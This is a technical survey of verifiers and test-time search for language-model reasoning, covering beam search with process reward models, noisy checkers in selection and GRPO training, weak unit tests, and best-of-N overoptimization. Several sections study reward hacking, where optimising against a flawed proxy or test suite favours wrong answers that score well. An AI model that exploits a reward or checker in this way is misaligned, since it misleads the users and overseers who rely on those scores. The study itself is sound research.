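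Comparing the methods at the same number of finished solutions favors guided search, which drafted eight candidates for each path it kept, so the generator wrote roughly eight times as much text. With equal computation, guided search would fall further behind at 32 paths. It could also lose its lead at one path, since a system could use the same computation to generate eight complete solutions and select one with the scorer.

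Measuring coverage favors repeated sampling, however, because it leaves out the step of picking one answer from the 32 solutions. These results therefore do not show which method would return the right answer more often. Coverage is the appropriate measure when an exact checker can identify the correct solution, as in formal theorem proving.

To find out why guided search failed, the team examined beam searches guided by the value model with K = 64 and b = 8. They called a path viable if at least one of several continuations sampled from it reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the dataset and generator, the value model discarded every viable path at some step. In the rest, the generator produced no viable path at some step. Adding candidates at each step did not help and sometimes made results worse, as larger pools of finished answers sometimes do.

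Yu and colleagues tried relying less on the scores by drawing the surviving paths at random, with higher-scoring paths more likely to be drawn. A temperature setting controlled how much the scores mattered. At the highest setting, 10, a path scored 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn first as a path scored 0, so the choice was almost uniform. The system still kept a viable path more often than when it took the eight highest-scoring paths, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on MATH problems at a difficulty level absent from training.

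The scores still clearly helped when the system kept only one path. When it keeps eight, variety matters too, since the eight highest-scoring paths may resemble one another and share a mistake. In another test, the generator completed each unfinished path once and the same scorer rated the result. Selecting paths by that score alone also improved selection, by 1.7 to 6.0 points, which suggests that the scorer rated finished solutions more accurately than unfinished ones. The team measured both changes at individual selection steps, so their effect on the number of problems solved is unknown.

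Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers each method returned on 23 sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and the Qwen team's 7B process reward model as the scorer. The token counts below are relative to best-of-8 and cover the generator's text, including discarded branches.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score after the last step | 72.7% | 1.0 |
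| Beam search, four paths | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Greedy search, six candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Majority vote over eight samples | 71.4% | 1.0 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |
| Coverage of the eight samples | 79.8% | 1.0 |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8, despite using far more computation. A majority vote using as many tokens as the tree search could have drawn on nearly 90 samples instead of eight. Greedy search used the fewest tokens of any method in the table, about a third fewer than best-of-8, and came within 1.1 points of it. Sampling 20 candidates per step instead of six did not improve greedy search.

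Best-first search extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree. It reached a final answer only 53% of the time, probably because short partial solutions often score higher than longer ones, so the search keeps returning to them.

The tree-search average depends heavily on one dataset. On the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, tree search scored 31.7% while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. A gap that large looks more like a technical fault than a weakness in reasoning. Without that dataset, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, which is roughly a tie, though tree search used eleven times as much compute. Several of the other datasets are so small that one or two problems can move their scores by several points, so the 0.4-point difference means little.

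The team attributes this to the reward model being less reliable further from the answer. The correlation between its score and whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on datasets unlike GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the reward model's training problems.

Some of that decline would occur even with a perfect scorer. Early in a solution the outcome is still uncertain, so even the best possible score is a probability, which cannot correlate perfectly with whether the final answer is right. Solutions averaged fewer than ten steps, so the earlier measurement also comes only from longer solutions, which are probably those to harder problems. Greedy search, which depends on early scores at every step, did significantly worse than best-of-8, and this is stronger evidence against those scores. The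 tree search scored only finished solutions, so its result provides little evidence about early scores.

This study tested one generator and one scorer. Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from reward models with similar weaknesses, but a reward model designed for search might do better.

### Scoring a step by its progress

A scorer that judges correctness can give the top score to a step that only restates the question, because the step contains no errors, while one that predicts success gives a high score to almost any step that follows a promising start, even if the step makes success less likely. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) proposed scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success.

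Let V(s) be the probability of reaching the right answer from an unfinished solution s, and Q(s, a) the probability after adding step a. The progress made by the step is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this quantity the advantage, and the team calls a model that predicts it a process advantage verifier. Their example has two unfinished solutions, X and Y, with three possible next steps each:

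| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| X2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| X3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Y1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Y2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Y3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

If the beam holds two paths, ranking by the chance of success keeps X1 and X2 and drops Y, even though X2 was a step backward. Ranking by progress keeps Y1 and X1.

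If the probabilities are exact and the generator completes each surviving path once, independently, keeping X1 and X2 gives an 86.5% chance of at least one success, while keeping Y1 and X1 gives 85%, so progress is not obviously the better criterion here. Ranking by progress can help only when those assumptions fail. For example, two paths with the same beginning may fail together, and a scorer that overrates that beginning will overrate everything that follows. Ranking by progress protects against both problems by keeping more varied paths.

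The team's beam search combines the two quantities in one score:

score = Q(s, a) for the generator + α × A(s, a) for a prover

The constant α sets how much weight progress gets, and the prover is a different model or procedure used to measure that progress. The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails whatever step is taken, and a very strong one succeeds even after a useless step, so measured progress is close to zero in both cases.

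A simple way to strengthen a generator is to give it several attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a step raises the generator's chance of success from 10% to 20% on a single attempt, it raises the chance from 34% to 59% with four attempts, a gain of 25 points instead of 10. With 32 attempts, the chance rises from 96.6% to 99.9%, a gain of only about 3 points. In the team's tests with their smallest generator, four attempts worked better than 2, 8, 16 or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter generator, a prover based on the 9-billion-parameter model worked better than one based on the larger model.

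Setlur and colleagues tested three Gemma generators on MATH problems, training the verifiers on success rates over sampled continuations. Beam search with the combined score was 8 to 10 points more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. They also measured how much computation beam search saved in matching best-of-128. They report a saving of 1.5 to 5 times in the main summary but 5 to 10 times in a later passage, so the lower range is safer to use.

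That comparison changes both the score and how the system uses it. Two further tests with the 9-billion-parameter generator help separate these effects. When the new verifier only ranked 128 finished solutions, it was about 4 points more accurate than the outcome reward model, so a substantial part of the gain did not require search. In the other test, which kept the beam search fixed and changed only the score, the combined score was about eight times as compute-efficient as the predicted chance of success alone. This is the best evidence that measuring progress improves guidance.

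Beam search with the combined score also had higher coverage than independent sampling, with up to 128 paths. Yu and colleagues found lower coverage for guided search with 32 paths, but the Gemma result shows that this does not always happen. However, the Gemma search sampled three next steps for each path in its beam, and the comparison again matched the number of paths rather than the amount of computation.

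The size of the verifiers complicates the result. The team built all its process advantage verifiers from a 9-billion-parameter model, even for the 2-billion-parameter generator. The reported saving was fivefold with the 2-billion generator, twofold with the 9-billion one and 1.5-fold with the 27-billion one. A larger model's better knowledge of mathematics could explain some of this pattern, but not why the combined score beat predicted success in the same search. The main comparisons also omit majority voting.

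### Searches that remember earlier candidates

Beam search permanently discards the candidates its scorer misjudges as poor. Other searches store earlier candidates and can return to them, so a less accurate scorer may still be useful. In *L2G-SR*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that explains a set of measurements.

Symbolic regression usually uses numerical error to guide the search, but this can favor formulas of the wrong form. Near zero, x − x³/6 closely fits the values of sin x although it contains no sine. The researchers therefore trained a verifier to estimate how much a candidate's structure differs from the hidden target formula's. They represent each formula as a tree of operations and variables, count the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, and divide by the size of the target's tree. The measure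 ignores the values of constants, so 2x + 3 and 5x + 7 are at distance 0, while sin x and cos x are at distance 1/2. The training data came from a pool of about 92 million synthetic pairs of formulas.

In each round, the system picks a stored formula to revise. It chooses by error on held-out data in half the rounds and by predicted structural distance in the other half. One call to a language model suggests changes, another writes four new formulas, and a program fits their constants. The system then keeps the top formulas under both rankings. When the search ends, it returns a simple formula from those with the lowest error. The learned distance score isn't used directly in that final choice, so any benefit must come from guiding the search.

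For the ablation, Huang and colleagues replaced the predicted distance with held-out error everywhere and kept the rest of the system the same, including the budget of 400 proposed formulas. They ran both versions three times on 44 physics problems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the language model. They counted a formula as accurate if its predictions were within 1% of the true values after they discarded the worst 5% of test points. The full system was accurate in 118 of 132 runs (89.4%), and the version guided only by error was accurate in 98 (74.2%). With the learned score, the final formulas were also closer in structure to the targets, with an average distance of 0.24 instead of 0.36.

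In one problem, the system selected a formula for revision because its predicted structure was better than a rival's, even though its error was about 20 times as large. The revised formula matched the test data almost exactly.

The scorer provided this benefit even though it was weak, with a correlation of only 0.33 between predicted and true structural distance on the physics problems. A mistaken score does little harm because the search still uses numerical error to guide half its rounds and to protect a share of the stored formulas.

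Because the correlation is weak, the gain might instead come from greater variety among the stored formulas, which any different ranking would produce, even one unrelated to structure. A run with shuffled or random scores in place of the predicted distance would test this, but the ablation did not include one. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the error-only version varied considerably between its three runs, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points.

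A verifier can guide search only if it influences the next proposal, even when the verifier is not learned. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* uses language models to design operators for solving differential equations on a grid. The model proposes only the form of an operator. One program computes the coefficients, and another tests whether the operator satisfies the required identities and meets fixed limits on error. The experimental conditions differed in what the model could see of earlier attempts.

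| Source of proposals | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| Random search | 32 of 240 (13.3%) |
| Language model, no record of earlier attempts | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |
| Language model, earlier designs only | 32 of 120 (26.7%) |
| Language model, earlier designs with full test results | 66 of 120 (55.0%) |
| Sampling based on expert knowledge, no language model | 120 of 240 (50.0%) |

The increase from 13.3% to 55.0% combines the effects of using a language model and giving it feedback. Without any record, the language model did little better than random search, so nearly all of the increase appeared only when it received the record and test results. The comparison is confounded because the researchers generated the schedule of models and roles separately for each condition. Expert knowledge worked nearly as well without a language model. The best single operator came from the condition that showed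 earlier designs without their test results, so a higher acceptance rate did not guarantee a better top operator.

In the comparison described earlier, the checker accepted revised proposals about as often as fresh ones, so repairing individual failures does not explain the higher acceptance rate. Revision may have had little advantage because changing one part of a design would rarely fix the failure. Of 638 designs for which no valid coefficients existed and the program could identify the conflicting requirements, 637 violated the same set of equations, which involve the whole operator. A record of full test results could still help the model choose a different overall form.

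## Verifiers with known error rates and reward models searched too far

Nobody knows a trained verifier's error rate in advance, so it is hard to tell how much its errors reduce accuracy. Yi Hou's *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* measures this reduction directly by adding known amounts of error to an error-free checker. The simulated discriminators in the tree-search experiments had the same purpose, but here the candidates stay fixed and only the choice among them changes.

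### Flipping a checker's verdicts

The pool is the one introduced at the start, with 32 answers from a 1-billion-parameter base model to each of 512 GSM8K problems. The exact checker compares each answer with the key. Hou corrupted it by reversing each verdict with a fixed probability and, in a separate condition, replaced it with a check for the required answer tags. The last column shows the results of training the model with the same corrupted checkers supplying the reward.

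| Checker | Best-of-32 accuracy | Share of selection's gain kept | Share of training's gain kept, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% | 14% | 61%, 83% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% | 0% | not tested |
| Format only | 21.3% | 1% | 30%, 16% |

A random pick is right 20.9% of the time and a majority vote 45.5%. With 10% of its verdicts flipped, choosing by the checker beats the majority vote by 7.6 points. With 30% flipped, it does 16.8 points worse than the vote, even though about 70% of the checker's verdicts are still right. The format check fails for a different reason. About 94% of the model's responses to GSM8K's test questions had the right format, and most of those were wrong, so passing the check gives almost no information about whether the answer is correct.

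The size of these losses follows from how rare right answers are. Suppose a sample is right with probability p and the checker flips its verdict with probability e. It accepts a right sample with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability e, so

chance that an accepted sample is right = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

With e = 0.1, the probability that an accepted sample is right is 0.90 when p is 0.5 but only 0.32 when p is 0.05. When p is 0.05, there are 19 wrong samples for every right one, and accepting a tenth of the wrong ones gives about two false acceptances for each true one. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a sample is right by (1 − e)/e. That factor is 9 at a 10% flip rate, 2.3 at 30% and 1 at 50%, where the checker is no better than a coin toss.

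Putting the pool's average accuracy of 20.9% into the formula gives 70% at a 10% flip rate, well above the 53.1% that Hou measured. The average doesn't show how much accuracy varies between questions. For 23% of them, the pool contains no right answer for a checker to select.

Iyengar gives a more general formula, for a checker that accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. The system draws N samples, returns a random one from those accepted, and fails if it accepts none. With a = τp for the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) for the chance that it is accepted,

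accuracy = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The first factor is the checker's precision, and the second is the chance that it accepts at least one sample. With p = 0.05 and a 10% flip rate again, 32 samples give 81% coverage but only 32% accuracy. More samples can barely raise that accuracy because the second factor is already above 0.99.

Nearly all of that loss comes from false positives. Eliminating false negatives, while the checker still accepted 10% of wrong answers, would raise precision only from 32% to 34%. Eliminating false positives instead would raise it to 100%, and the remaining 10% false-negative rate would only mean drawing a few extra samples. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly concludes that how far sampling methods in general fall short depends on both the generator's coverage and the verifier's trade-off between the two kinds of error.

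### The same checker as a training reward

For the training half, Hou used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The model writes a group of eight answers to a question, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push, called the advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

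After 80 rounds of this with the exact checker, accuracy on GSM8K's test questions rose from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so the errors did not measurably reduce accuracy. Results with 30% flipped are available only for a separate set of questions after 60 rounds, where the two runs achieved 61% and 83% of the exact checker's gain.

Hou's first explanation is that training averages over verdicts, while selection takes a maximum. Each training round uses 256 verdicts, and their independent errors largely cancel over many rounds. Selection returns a single answer, so if the checker accepted it by mistake, no other verdicts offset the error. Hou adds that selection becomes more sensitive as N grows, because the top candidates have nearly equal scores. This fits a graded score better than a checker that only accepts or rejects, since all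 accepted answers tie for first. Under Iyengar's formula, accuracy with such a checker rises with N and then levels off rather than falling.

The second explanation is normalization. Let η be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Flips shrink and shift the expected reward, changing it from η to (1 − 2e)η + e. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the shrinkage. Hou concludes that the main effect of the flips cancels exactly.

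I think... no such exactness follows, because the flips shrink only the *expected* rewards.

The actual rewards are still zeros and ones, and their standard deviation includes the noise. In a large group where the checker accepts a share q of the answers and flips a share e of its verdicts, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by (1 − 2e)/√(q(1 − q)). Without flips, the gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that are right. A 10% flip rate shrinks the gap by 20% when p is 0.5 and by half when p is 0.05. The optimizer, Adam, can compensate for a uniform shrinkage, but not for a larger shrinkage on hard questions than on easy ones. Even so, the gap stays positive as long as fewer than half the verdicts are flipped, so on average training still favors right answers at every level of difficulty.

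The percentages for the two uses also have different bases. For selection, 100% is the 56.3-point gain from a perfect choice among 32 answers. For training, 100% is the 26.1-point gain from 80 rounds with the exact checker, a condition Hou ran only once. All of these results come from one small model on school arithmetic.

The most important limit is that the errors are random. Hou's program bases each flip on the exact text of the response, so two wordings of the same wrong answer get independent verdicts, and no type of mistake is consistently rewarded. The format check, by contrast, consistently rewards good formatting. Training on it raised the share of well-formatted responses to 97% but accuracy only to 26.0% and 22.5%. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

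*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the broader claim that this training tolerates errors, arguing that earlier evidence came largely from "noisy" datasets that still contained correct answers. Corrections designed for independent errors gave no significant improvement when the errors depended on the question. Where such corrections help, the gains can be small. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates a reward model's two error rates from a small labeled set and uses them to adjust the training reward. On APPS, a programming benchmark, this raised accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% with one small model and from 8.55% to 8.68% with another.

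### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Real checkers make the same mistakes repeatedly. One task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also turned decimals into whole numbers. The function passed because the tests contained only whole numbers, and rerunning them would not catch the error.

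Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep generating programs until one passes a verifier. They used the original tests from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and used much larger test suites for the same problems to judge whether the programs were correct. For most models, they sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

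Resampling can't raise a model's accuracy above the verifier's precision, so a weak model whose passing programs are right 80% of the time can never match a strong model whose first attempts are right 90% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match GPT-4o for this reason. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong, mostly because some problems had poor tests.

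Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite trend across 17 models on HumanEval: the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because the two studies measure different things. Suppose, with made-up accuracies, that a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, and that every right program passes. If 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's also pass, then 88% of the weak model's passing programs are right, compared with 95% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

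Reward models show a similar effect at a fixed threshold. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong MATH-500 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. Unlike a test suite, a reward model has a threshold that can be reset. When Iyengar reset it for each generator so that 90% of that generator's right answers passed, the count fell to 9 of 19, which is what chance would give.

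Stroebl and colleagues also found that false positives became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This happens because easy problems drop out after a few attempts, leaving those on which a passing program is most likely to be wrong.

To find when to stop, they gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong program that passed a value of −C, and no answer a value of 0. Returning a passing program is then worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above C/(1 + C), or 80% when C is 4. With C at 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when they ignored the computation used. When C was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. When C was low, the best limit varied by model. False positives rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which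 could therefore use many more attempts. The team could not explain the difference.

These tests were written by people and rejected no right programs. Tests written by a language model would probably make both kinds of error.

### Reward models and overoptimization

When a verifier gives graded scores, a larger pool can make its choices worse, as happened with the grasping verifier.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. They studied reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the standard for true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses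 labeled by the gold model. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked the gold score of each one selected.

To measure how hard a method optimizes, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how far the distribution of returned responses has moved from the generator's own. For best-of-N it has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the generator's responses that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

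divergence = ∫ N·u^(N−1) log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

This grows slowly. It is 0.19 for two samples, 1.8 for 16, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held. The decline is gentle for best-of-N. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 samples and is still 0.95 at 1,000, but it is down to 0.66 at 60,000.

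Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, so the researchers could predict the peak for a given size. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is reassuring because it suggests that a stronger generator does not exploit a proxy's weaknesses sooner.

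The decline that Gao and colleagues observed means that the proxies' errors cannot all have been independent, normally distributed noise added to the true score. With only that kind of noise, selection would gain less than the proxy score suggested, but it would never do harm. If the noise varied as much as the true scores, for example, half of any lead in proxy score would be real. Hou's random flips fit this pattern, since they reduced the gain from selection to zero but not below it.

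Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, a fit to log M was almost as good (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but √(log M) fit the larger proxies better. The pattern held even when a third of the labels were wrong.

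Their theory gives a rough stopping rule, which is that the divergence should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. The divergence for best-of-N is close to log N − 1, so N should grow at most in proportion to the number of those comparisons. Both studies treat a reward model's preferences as the truth, so neither measures whether answers are correct.

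### Why right answers can lose at large N

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out the equivalent for answers that are either correct or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed, with their own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Going from one sample to two helps if correct answers score higher on average. At large N, the highest of N scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N), so the means stop mattering and the group with the larger standard deviation supplies the highest score.

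If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. Setting the two maxima equal gives the point where wrong answers catch up:

N* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

A small change in the spread of scores can change N* a lot. If right answers average one point higher than wrong ones and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1, N* is about 3,000 when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 and about 7 when it is 1.5.

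Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This could explain why the 2021 verifier did worse beyond 400 samples, although nobody has checked its scores for this pattern.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make weaker assumptions. They describe the reward model only by ε², its average squared error on the generator's responses, and the generator by a coefficient C that measures how rarely it writes good ones. If the aim is to match the generator's own right answers, C is 1/p. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most

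C/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term falls with N because good responses become more likely to appear, and the second rises because bad responses with inflated scores also become more likely to appear. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that one response in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score. The model's average squared error is 0.001, so it would look excellent on a test set. The chance that the pool contains such a response is 1% with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000.

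The best N is therefore finite, and it depends on an error that is hard to measure for any one prompt. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases best-of-N falls short of the best possible method even at its ideal N. This limitation matters less for right-or-wrong answers, where they expect a well-chosen N to be close to optimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches the compatible result that best-of-N can be optimal when judged by how often its response beats a rival method's, a measure that includes average accuracy on right-or-wrong tasks as a special case.

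### Relying less on the top score

Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability. It gives each response the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), with λ set so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. Best-of-N can make an overrated response up to N times as likely as it is under the generator, whereas the limit in InferenceTimePessimism depends on β and does not rise as more samples are drawn.

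They tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
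| Llama, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N was worse than a single answer on GSM8K and on the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. Pessimism removed most or all of that loss. With the Llama reward model, pessimism made no difference, and many of the other gaps are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for each task but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-N had done better at smaller N, so drawing fewer samples might have recovered much of the loss.

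Yano and colleagues' remedy draws fewer samples and needs no answer key. After at least 32 samples, their program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the higher one as the scores of right answers, and estimates N*. It stops if the lower distribution is wider and N* has passed. With the reward model most prone to the problem, it beat best-of-N and used fewer samples on the data where accuracy would otherwise have declined. It brought no gain where accuracy kept rising. The method relies on right answers scoring higher on average, which is least certain on the hard problems where a verifier is most needed.

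Other methods, such as soft best-of-N, draw a response at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes HedgeTune to tune such methods, and reports that hedging clearly outperforms ordinary best-of-N with little overhead. The tuning requires validation data with known true rewards. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried four degrees of softness with 75 candidate actions in 60 test cases. No setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the improvement modest.

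## Spending compute on verification or on more samples

A verifier that writes out its reasoning can catch errors missed by one that only outputs a score, and averaging several of its verdicts makes the result more consistent. But long checks take a lot of compute, so comparing such a verifier with majority voting over the same number of candidates makes it look better than it would at equal total compute.

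### The cost of a check, counted in samples

Suppose a generator writes N solutions at a cost of g each, and a verifier checks every solution M times at a cost of v per check. The total cost is Ng + NMv. For the same cost, a system without a verifier could take a majority vote over

(Ng + NMv)/g = N(1 + Mv/g) solutions.

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* reports the compute used to generate and check solutions on AIME 2025, a high-school math competition with 30 problems a year. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used an average of 2.0 × 10^16 arithmetic operations to write 32 solutions to a problem. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a generative verifier built from the same model, took 3.1 × 10^16 operations, about 1.55 times as many. With two checks per solution, a vote using the same total compute could include 32 × (1 + 2 × 1.55) ≈ 131 solutions.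 Comparing the two methods at 32 solutions each would therefore give the vote about a quarter of the compute used by the verification method.

By contrast, the study's own discriminative verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, used 4.1 × 10^14 operations to score all 32 solutions, fewer than generating one more solution would take. Comparing methods at equal sample counts is therefore nearly fair when the verifier uses so little compute.

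Measuring time instead of operations changes the comparison for small pools. On one H100 GPU, writing one solution took 273 seconds and writing four took 288, because the GPU works on them in parallel. Writing 32 took 1,434 seconds, scoring them took 1.7, and checking each twice with Heimdall took 3,424. Three extra solutions therefore add only 15 seconds to a user's wait, while checking a single solution twice adds 552.

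### Training a verifier to write its checks

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to verify solutions by producing text. In the simplest version, the model reads a problem and a solution, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". In the full version, the model first writes a step-by-step check.

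Training the full version requires examples of good checks. For GSM8K, the team gave Gemini 1.0 Pro a problem, a solution to check and a reference solution, then kept the checks it wrote with the correct verdict. The reference solution made the checks much more useful for training, but the team left it out of the training examples because the verifier would not have one when used. Adding ordinary correct solutions to the training data improved verification further, but adding too many made it worse.

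A written check can contain mistakes of its own, so the system samples K checks of each solution and averages their verdicts:

score = (1/K) × Σ P(Yes | problem, solution, check k), summed over k = 1 to K

The team normally averaged the scores from 32 written checks. In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. One solution treated $10 as the price of the pair, despite the word "each", and got $8 instead of $16. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the written checks averaged 0.0015.

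Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions. The version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing a check performed only as well as a discriminative verifier or slightly better, so most of the advantage came from writing the check. The trained verifiers also outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted as a judge with the same number of checks, although Gemini was the more capable model, which is good evidence that training contributed something beyond general ability.

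On MATH-500, the generative verifier needed only five solutions to match a discriminative verifier's best-of-32 accuracy, but it also wrote 160 checks. Zhang and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of solutions and did not count the compute used for checking.

### The budget at which checking overtakes voting

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) counted the compute used for verification. In each experiment, the same model or a fine-tuned copy of it wrote both solutions and checks, so a token took the same compute in either role. For S solutions with V checks each, they measured compute as S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. They set λ to 2 for trained verifiers and 1 for untrained ones, based on the maximum lengths they allowed. The formula leaves out the compute used to read the solutions, which slightly favors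 the verifier.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B generated the solutions, and a copy fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o verified them. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched the majority vote using a quarter as many solutions. But each checked solution took 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times as much computation as an unchecked one, so the verifier used about 16 times as much computation overall. With fewer checks per solution, it still needed eight times the vote's computation to match it.

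The table shows how much more computation generative verification needed to match the vote's best accuracy and to reach its own largest reported gain.

| Model | Problems | To match the vote | For the largest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
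| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | GPQA-Diamond (science) | not stated | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, untrained | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Checking solutions eventually outperforms voting because voting stops improving as more solutions are added. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting leveled off at about 128 solutions. Beyond that, a verifier can still improve results by choosing answers that few solutions reached. The 3.8% gain came at the top of the range tested. The largest setting, 256 solutions with 32 checks each, uses as much compute as 16,640 unchecked solutions, or 130 times as much as 128 unchecked solutions.

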